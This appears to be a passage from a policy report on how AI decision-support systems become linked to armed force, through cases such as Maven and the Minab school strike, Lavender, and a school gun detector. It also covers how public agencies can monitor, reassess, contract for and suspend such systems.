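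Comparing error rates can still mislead if the software increases the number of decisions. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 10% of the analysts' targets were mistaken and 1% of the system's, the number of mistaken targets would still rise from 10 a year to about 180.

Better results also wouldn't show that a person is deciding. A coordinator who accepted all 5,000 alerts without looking would make only 100 mistakes, far fewer than the careful *EduPanel* experts would. The county might reasonably want that accuracy when it uses the alerts to send out rescue teams. But it should then report that the software in effect determines where the teams go, and it shouldn't count the coordinator as a safeguard if anyone later proposes sending the same alerts to armed deputies.

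## Cases in which AI support was linked to force

Armed people have already acted on the output of decision-support systems, in war and outside an American school. The US military used a system called Maven to plan strikes on Iran, the Israeli army reportedly used Lavender and the Gospel to find targets in Gaza, and a Maryland school district used software that looks for guns in camera footage. Police in Dallas used a robot to kill a man, and officials in San Francisco debated whether to allow the same use of their city's police robots. These robots were remotely controlled, not AI, but they show how a tool can be put to a new use with hardly any change to its design.

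### Maven, from drone video to strike plans

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help intelligence analysts watch drone video. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer prepared for a House subcommittee in May, describes analysts who spent sixteen-hour days searching the footage for small anomalies. Maven's engineers thought software could scan the video and alert an analyst when an object of interest appeared. The county's detector does much the same for its search coordinator.

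Analysts had to work across eight disconnected screens, so better detection alone didn't help them enough. The Maven team therefore placed engineers with military units and built tools around their work. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product with more than 50,000 users. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans that covered the line of attack and the munitions.

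Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. In nine years it had gone from describing camera footage to recommending what to attack. Palantir built it on Gotham, a platform that police forces and private companies also use, so a civilian agency may already own closely related software.

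Maven's output goes to officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, who decide what to strike. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans always make the final call, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to check each target, because staff had probably prepared many of them in advance and several teams could work at once.

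Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces to strike some 13,000 targets, and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same statement, he says the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. The two claims may refer to different steps, but he doesn't define them. He also presents the war as proof that the system works, without saying how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes. A count of strikes can show that software made an army faster, but a legislator would also need the number of errors to judge whether it improved the army.

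Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the software used in Iran.

Maven's move into targeting was easy to foresee. Its first users were military analysts looking for threats, and a detection could lead to a strike if someone passed it to a unit that could fire. In 2018 Google, then a supplier, said its work on the project was for non-offensive uses only, while thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting that the technology could have lethal results. The employees were objecting to a foreseeable capability rather than the use Google intended, and they were right about where the system was heading.

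### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials and state media have given higher figures.

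The school shared a block with a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. But according to a military inquiry's preliminary findings, reported by The New York Times (2026) on 11 March, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

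An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool holding the analyst's note did not share data with the target database, and the people choosing targets never saw the note.

The published accounts largely agree about the outdated record but differ on what the software contributed. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but that human error was more likely. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed people. They said a fixed site like the Minab base would have been on a target list the US compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti concludes that the early speculation about AI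 "turned out to be wrong". That conclusion was premature, because the inquiry was still under way and Albergotti reports in the same article that Maven can suggest targets.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day. They said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

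Three of CNN's sources said that staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, staff overrode a correct warning from a computer system, which is the opposite of automation bias.

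These accounts could all be true. People may have failed to update a record, Maven may have turned that record into a recommendation, and hurried staff may have trusted the recommendation and dismissed the alert about the record's age. But the sources are anonymous, some may want to protect the software or their colleagues, and the Pentagon has not published the findings that would settle the matter. **No published official finding shows that AI played a role in the strike.** Bloomberg's report is the best evidence that it did, and it describes AI contributing to a human decision.

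It's harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. People can make this kind of error without AI. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the Central Intelligence Agency, using outdated maps, had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. A strike list drawn up entirely by hand could also have included the school. But a slower process would have given reviewers more time to compare old and new satellite images. Maven's speed may have mattered more than its recommendation, although nobody has shown that either.

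### What officials and Congress have said since

Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the Defense Secretary for a publication date, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October.

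In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, Democratic members of Congress asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. A yes to the first question would confirm part of Bloomberg's account. The second matters because officials can give a general assurance that humans make the final call without saying what those humans checked.

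Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This appears to be the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or its investigators, so the hearing was a poor source on what Maven did at Minab. The witnesses' general warning is consistent with the experiments on human approval, but it isn't evidence about this strike.

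Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. That could help if the AI compares each target with recent images and public information, since, as Albergotti notes, even an internet search could have revealed the school. It would help much less if the AI checked one military database against another with the same mistake.

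An assessor could have foreseen that a record might be outdated, since Belgrade was a famous precedent and the alerts CNN described suggest that someone had planned for the problem. But tracing only where Maven's output goes, as in the county's graph, would not have revealed this risk. The assessor would also have had to trace the inputs and check which database each recommendation comes from, how old the entry is, and whether an analyst who spots a mistake can correct it. The county could have the same problem if an outdated map showed an empty barn where a family now lives.

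### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission included in its hearing record. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that the Gospel recommended buildings to attack.

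The officers said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked person entered the family home, and the air force could then bomb the house. People handled the output at several points, but 20 seconds gave the officer little time to find a mistake.

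According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results and found about 90% correct. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, some 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. This figure is rough because the list changed over time and the army did not attack everyone on it. It is also unclear what the army counted as "correct". One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, because the people preparing it had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the people checking the results used the same loose definition, they would have counted such a worker as a correct result.

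The Israeli army disputes much of this. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. The two descriptions of Lavender overlap, because a database that combines many sources and sorts the results can give an analyst a ranked list of names. The important disagreement is over how much analysts then checked those names, and outsiders can't settle it without the army's records.

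The army has been more open about the Gospel. In November 2023 it described the system on its website as a way to produce targets quickly, and said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. The match could improve because the software got better or because analysts agreed with everything it recommended. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, had said earlier that year that its target-finding system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas people had previously found about 50 a year. Unless the number of analysts grew at the same rate, each target would get less attention.

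These systems were built to find targets, so their connection with weapons was obvious. An assessor could usefully have predicted how their parts would combine. A list of suspects, an alert that someone has come home and a short approval step are each easier to defend alone than together, when they lead to a strike on a house with a family inside. The assessor could also have estimated how long analysts would have for each target by comparing the expected number of targets with the number of trained analysts.

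### A bomb-disposal robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then took shelter in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him. It was probably the first time US police had used a robot to kill someone.

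The robot had no AI and made no recommendation. The police had bought it to inspect and destroy suspicious packages from a safe distance, and operators used its cameras to control it throughout. Once they had attached the explosive, the robot was directly connected to a weapon.

The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have exposed officers to grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved. Critics worried more about the precedent, because using a robot removes the immediate danger to police that normally helps to justify killing a suspect. Defenders could answer that the gunman still threatened anyone who came near, and that waiting was also risky.

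Brown said his team had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes, but an assessor could have predicted something like it years earlier. Bomb-disposal robots already carried small charges to destroy packages, and American soldiers in Iraq had reportedly strapped mines to similar machines. A purchasing form that listed the robot's purpose as "bomb disposal" would have been accurate but would have missed this use. The county's drone has the same problem because of its latch. The county should decide who may change the payload before an emergency, because nobody will want to debate policy during one.

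### San Francisco changes its mind

San Francisco did hold the debate in advance. A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to get their governing body's approval for a policy on military equipment, which includes some robots. The policy must describe the equipment's capabilities as well as its authorised uses. San Francisco's police department had 17 robots, about a dozen of them working, which it used mostly for bomb disposal and for inspecting dangerous places. None carried a weapon. The department said it had no plans to fit them with guns, but that a robot could carry an explosive charge to reach a violent suspect.

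Supervisor Aaron Peskin added wording to an early draft of the policy that barred robots from using force against anyone. The police replaced this with wording that let them use robots for lethal force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was adequate. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, after adding that officers must first try or consider alternatives and that only a few senior commanders could authorise lethal force by robot. A week later, after protests, the board banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

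Nobody was hurt, and only the permission to use the robots changed that week, not the robots themselves. Supporters of the original policy could argue that it was safer because it named who could give the order, whereas Dallas had improvised. The same argument applies to any foreseeable capability that an agency might want in an emergency. But written permission also makes the use more likely, because it tells officers that the option exists and encourages them to train for it. The reversal was reasonable for a city with no such use planned.

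This case is the best evidence here for asking about capabilities before anything goes wrong. The law required a written policy, so the police had to state that robots could carry explosives, and the public could object. The Dallas example also made the danger easy to imagine. A city buying a newer kind of machine might have no such precedent to prompt the question.

### A bag of chips in Maryland

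The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software from the company Omnilert to look for guns in its security camera video. When the software detects a possible gun, it sends an image to people who check it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a student outside Kenwood High School. He had been eating Doritos after football practice and had put the crumpled bag in his pocket.

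The district's security staff looked at the alert, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal, who apparently did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Several police cars arrived, and officers drew their guns, handcuffed the student and searched him. They found no weapon, and nobody fired.

Omnilert acknowledged that the student had no gun but said the process had worked as intended, because the software had passed a possible threat to people for verification. The district's superintendent made a similar point. The software is supposed to flag doubtful images and leave the judgement to people, and the people assigned to judge this image got it right. But armed police still confronted an unarmed student, which the check was meant to prevent.

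The alert went to the security staff, who checked it. It also went to the principal and on to the police by a separate route that did not depend on the result of the check. A graph like the county's would have shown this route to armed officers bypassing the people responsible for verification. In hazard analysis terms, the missing command was "stand down". The error therefore differed from those in most experiments on automation bias, where the same person sees the advice and decides whether to act on it.

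County council member Izzy Patoka called on the district to review its procedures. The most useful remedy would be to let only the verification team call the police, and to send any cancellation automatically to everyone who received the alert. Waiting for verification would delay the police, which could lead to deaths if the gun were real. If that delay is unacceptable, the district could notify police immediately but mark the alert as unverified, and make sure any cancellation reaches the officers in their cars.

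This harm was highly foreseeable. A gun detector exists partly to summon armed people, and no detector is perfect. If a district connected 5,000 cameras to such software and each camera produced only one false alert in ten years, staff would still have to deal with 500 false alerts a year. A school that had tested only whether the software could recognise guns would not know what happened to those alerts.

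### Would a question about triggering weapons have caught them?

Under the strictest reading of the weapon question in Washington's bill, the system itself must set off or deliver the weapon. The table applies this reading and compares it with the broader question of whether a path to a weapon exists.

| Case | Link to the weapon | Strict reading | Path to a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Officers approve targets and plans | No | Yes |
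| Lavender and the Gospel | Analysts and commanders approve targets | No | Yes |
| Dallas robot | Explosive on the robot's arm, set off by police | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco robots | None attached, but they could carry explosives | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland alert | School staff call armed police | No | Yes |

Dallas was the only case in which anyone attached a weapon to the machine. In all three AI cases, people passed the system's output to those who had weapons. A strict question about whether a system could trigger a weapon would therefore have caught only the two cases that didn't involve AI. Washington's bill would have missed the robots too, because it covered only automated decision systems, and a robot that an officer steers by hand doesn't make or support a decision in the bill's sense.

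The Maryland case also shows that the word "trigger" is too narrow. No officer fired, so literally nobody triggered a weapon, but officers pointed guns at a student because of a software alert. A better question for civilian agencies would be whether the output could send an armed person to someone or aim a weapon at them. The county would then have to report that its detector could send deputies after a hiker, even with no drone involved.

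Still, a better question would have had a limited effect. The Pentagon and the Israeli army would have answered yes, since they wanted help with targeting, and the Maryland district knew that gun alerts could bring police. Beyond a yes, the assessor needs to know what happens when the output is wrong, how much time the person approving it has, and whether a correction will arrive in time. If the army conducts a legal weapons review, the reviewers could set conditions on those points.

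Asking directly whether a system could trigger a weapon is more useful when force is not part of its purpose, because buyers of such systems have the least reason to think of weapons unprompted. The question would have led Dallas to consider the robot's arm before 2016, and it would lead the county to consider its latch and its link to the regional command system.

### What case reports leave out

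Case reports are good evidence that something can happen, so one well-documented case is enough for an agency to add a capability to its form. After Dallas, no police force could reasonably call an explosive on a robot unforeseeable, and after Kenwood, no school can say the same of an armed police response to a cancelled alert.

These cases are very poor evidence of how often AI support is linked to force. The Maryland alert became news because police handcuffed a student, whereas reporters have nothing to cover when staff quickly dismiss an alert. The same selection hides near misses, such as a wrong target that an officer removed, and successes, such as a real gun found in time. Dividing the one famous mistake in Iran by the 13,000 targets there wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because nobody outside the military knows how many other strikes were mistaken, or for how many targets Maven's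 recommendation made a difference.

Secrecy affects the military cases most. Reporters rely on people willing to talk, who may have seen only part of the process, and several outlets may repeat a single leak. The Decoder, for example, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day of the Iran war, whereas The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, so someone may have confused the two figures.

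Even the military may not know whether it used AI in a strike. When the Pentagon faced questions about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If that was true, no investigator could have established whether the software played a part in the deaths, because nobody had kept the necessary records.

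## Monitoring a system after purchase

Records of use help an inquiry after something goes wrong, and they help an agency notice when its original assessment is out of date. Suppose the county examined its person-finding software in March. By June, the vendor could have replaced the model, the technician could have added the "send drone" button, and the sheriff's office could have its own logins. Coordinators might also have noticed that the software finds illegal campers as easily as lost hikers, and using it that way requires no technical change.

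Replacing a model can change a system more than the new version number suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new model that completely replaces it. If the county's regional command system includes a language model, an update that looks routine may therefore install a model that nobody at the county has tested.

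The Pentagon's Maven system went through several such changes as its use moved from drone video to targeting. Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that it began to use mobile phone locations and social media. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's geographic intelligence work, and military commands expanded their use of the system. Each change could have seemed modest, but an assessment of the 2017 project would have covered very little of the later system.

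### What an agency can watch

No single record covers all these changes. The table gives examples from the county's case.

| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Someone outside the search team kept the drone on one person for an hour | Positions that a user read aloud or photographed |
| Permission and interface changes | The detector's account can now send commands to the autopilot | Changes on another agency's network |
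| Version notices | The vendor has added tracking | Changes the vendor thought too small to mention |
| Data-sharing requests | The sheriff wants live positions | Informal sharing |
| Incident and near-miss reports | A deputy set off after a hiker before anyone had checked the alert | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Staff and public complaints | A walker says a drone followed her home | Harm to people who don't know the county uses the software |

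The record of permission and interface changes is probably the most useful for finding a connection between the system and a weapon, because it is short and shows a new connection before anyone has used it. Usage logs are much longer and need interpretation, since an hour spent following one person might be a pursuit or a careful rescue. A log entry should at least give the software version, the output, who received it and what they did next.

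Data-sharing requests also give early warning. Even if the county refuses the sheriff's request, it learns that someone nearby has a reason to complete the path. Near-miss reports depend on staff believing they won't get into trouble for filing them. A coordinator who expects a reprimand will cancel the alert without reporting it.

### When to assess again, and who can stop the system

The county doesn't need a new assessment when the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in a menu. It does need one when:

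- The system produces a new kind of output, or sends an existing output to someone new.
- The software, or an account it uses, gains the power to send commands.
- A person who had to approve something no longer has to, or has much less time.
- The vendor replaces the model or unlocks a function.
- Another agency gains access, or staff adopt a new use.
- An error leads to force, or nearly does.

After any of these, the analyst should trace the outputs again, and a new model or function also calls for new capability tests. Small changes can add up without any one of them prompting a check, so the county should also repeat the whole assessment on a fixed schedule, perhaps yearly. If the logs stop, the county should investigate.

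The coordinator on duty should be able to stop the system immediately without asking anyone. An official who doesn't answer to the people using the software should decide on any longer suspension, and those users shouldn't be able to restart the system on their own. Vermont's H.752 would have given the state's technology agency only the power to ask another department to stop.

Suspending the system can also lead to deaths if a hiker is missing that night. The county could cut the link to the regional command system but leave the coordinator's screen running, which would remove the danger from armed deputies while the search continued. It should also practise searching without the software. In March 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products and gave them up to 180 days to do it. An agency that depends on a system that heavily can't suspend it at short notice, even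 if its policy allows it to.

### GAO's monitoring practices

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is an accountability framework for federal agencies and others that use AI. It has four parts, on governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for agencies and procedures for auditors. GAO drew on a forum of 23 experts in September 2020, a literature review, and checks by programme officials and specialists. The monitoring part contains five practices:

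1. **Planning.** The agency plans continuous or routine monitoring.
2. **Drift.** It decides how far the data and the model's results may move from their starting point before it must act. The county's detector might drift if hikers started wearing a colour it rarely saw in training.
3. **Traceability.** It documents what monitoring found and what it did in response.
4. **Ongoing assessment.** It checks whether the system is still useful in current conditions.
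5. **Scaling.** It identifies the conditions under which it may expand the system beyond its current use.

The first four practices mostly help an agency check that a system still does its job. A detector could pass all four checks while a deputy used it to follow people, because that wouldn't make it less accurate. Scaling comes closest to addressing unplanned uses, but it works much better when an agency decides to expand a system than when staff expand it without a decision. The county could address this by adding permission changes and new recipients to its monitoring plan.

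GAO's page for the framework still has the June 2021 edition and lists no revision. The framework is guidance, not law. GAO later audited the Pentagon and found projects that didn't closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

### What the law requires after deployment

White House memorandum M-25-21, in force since April 2025, requires US federal agencies to monitor high-impact AI for performance and security problems and for harm to people's rights. Agencies must design the monitoring to detect changes to the system, its data or the setting where they use it. They had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the memorandum's minimum practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply unless an official grants a waiver.

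This rule suits problems like the county's, because a new link to armed officers is a change of setting. But it applies only to uses that the agency already counts as high-impact, and it exempts national security systems. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies have put out to tender since October 2025. It directs agencies to include monitoring terms and to have vendors give notice before adding new AI features.

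The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer, here the public body. The provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 if someone has died. The public body must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system *according to the instructions* may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Police don't have to hand over sensitive operational data for this purpose.

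The Act also places the provider's duties on anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose. A rescue service that bought a simple mapping tool and began using it to decide which emergency calls come first could therefore take on the vendor's legal duties. These duties follow the same timetable as the Act's other high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposed delay, they would apply to listed uses from December 2027 at the latest.

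### What a contract can add

A county can ask for much of this in its contract, whether or not a law requires it. Four duties matter most, and each gives the county evidence about the system as well as control over it.

The vendor should disclose what the product can do beyond the stated purpose, including functions it has locked or sells separately. If the vendor states in writing that the product does no tracking, the county can check later versions against that statement and has a remedy if it was false. The vendor should also give notice before it changes the model, the outputs or the interfaces, because after an automatic update the county's assessment is already out of date. The vendor should let the county keep the old version while it tests the new one.

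The right to test should cover locked functions and allow independent testers, and the vendor shouldn't be able to forbid them from sharing results with other public bodies. The contract should also give the county its own copy of the logs in a readable format, both during the contract and after it ends. Toh and Ayoub question whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems, so a county shouldn't assume that a vendor will supply logs on request.

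Large vendors may refuse to negotiate with a small buyer. Several counties could buy together, or a state could negotiate the terms once for all of them. If the vendor still won't promise notice of changes, the county can turn off automatic updates. If the product doesn't allow that, the county can keep it away from anything connected to armed people.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on use

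A contract can also limit how the buyer uses a system. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed its military customers some uses that it denied to commercial ones, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

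On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to the California court's account of the undisputed facts. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March.

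The Pentagon issued the designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the narrower statute. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no sound basis for treating it as a potential saboteur. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 procurement law by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower statute, but read the 2018 law as covering more.

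On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The second designation remains in effect in the meantime.

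#### Who should decide

The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command determine how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to a court declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If commanders did have to phone a vendor during an operation, that would be a serious practical problem.

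Anthropic said it accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to particular operations. It argued that its limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government can choose not to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

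The two sides were partly answering different questions. The term "all lawful uses" defines what the military may do with Claude, but not what Claude can do reliably. A developer's warning about reliability is evidence a buyer should want, though the Pentagon can fairly reply that it tests the models itself and can weigh the warning against its own results. Anthropic's argument about surveillance is a weaker reason to let a vendor decide, because it concerns a gap in the law that legislators would normally fill. A company may still refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and the buyer may go elsewhere. It is harder to say whether the government may also penalise the company for refusing.

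The appeals court's majority saw the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its opinions. It held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was never meant to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits on use. She warned that a replacement vendor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If vendors believe this, they may also become less willing to tell buyers where their products are unsafe, and public bodies would lose one of their best sources of information on capabilities.

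#### What the limits could control

Only the military and its contractors could have known whether anyone had breached Anthropic's two limits. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it couldn't see the military's prompts. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

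The courts also considered whether the vendor could change the system after delivery. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access to deployed models, which are static. The appeals court's majority replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Both points are right, so the time to test is whenever a new version replaces the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test every new Claude model before approving it, and the California court noted that the government hadn't explained in its record why that would be insufficient.

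### Cost, secrecy and alerts that nobody reads

Many agencies lack the staff to monitor a system after purchase. In the testimony *Artificial Intelligence*, Ariga (2023), then GAO's chief data scientist, described a severe federal shortage of digital expertise. One official at a GAO discussion said their agency alone had more than 2,000 unfilled positions that required digital skills. A small county may have only one technician, who also makes the changes to the system.

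Suppose a county runs 60 AI products and receives one vendor notice a week for each. Staff would receive 3,120 notices a year, and spending five minutes on each would take 260 hours. After a few months, somebody would start deleting them unread. If only four of the products are close to armed people, reading the notices for those four would take about 17 hours a year, which even a small county could manage.

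Police and armed forces have a different objection, that monitoring records could help suspects or enemies. This is a good reason not to publish live logs, but an inspector with the right clearance could still read them and publish only the number of reassessments and suspensions. An inspector inside the same organisation may feel pressure to approve, though, and outsiders would have little way to check. Toh and Ayoub note that the US military keeps even its inventories of AI secret.

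Logs can also be used for surveillance. The detector's log would hold the position of every walker it noticed, including people who were never lost, and the sheriff might ask for it later. Supervisors could also use it to monitor coordinators' every click. The county could keep records of permission changes for years but delete most walkers' positions after a few months, unless a law or an investigation requires keeping them longer. Deleting them would destroy some evidence, but a permanent map of who walks where would itself be a harmful capability.

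Even a short list of alerts is useless if staff dismiss them, as they reportedly did with warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on Minab. The county should therefore block the most dangerous changes until they are approved, instead of relying on alerts. If a named official outside the search team must approve command rights before the detector's account can gain them, an unread message delays the change instead of letting it through.

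A public body can base the amount of monitoring on how many changes it would take to connect the system to a weapon or an armed person, with more monitoring when fewer changes are needed.

| Changes needed | Suitable monitoring |
|---|---|
| None: the path exists | Approval before any change to the model, permissions or recipients; monthly review of logs by someone outside the team; planted errors to test operators |
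| One | A block on that change; quarterly review of permissions and sharing requests |
| Two or more | Vendor notices and complaints as they arrive; a yearly check of connections |

These intervals are judgements, and no experiment supports choosing monthly over quarterly. The county also needs to recheck a product's level after setting it, because one new connection can move a mapping tool from the bottom row to the middle one, and a second can complete the path. A yearly check could miss both for months, so whoever approves new connections to the drone, the dispatch system or the regional command system should first check the level of every product at the other end.
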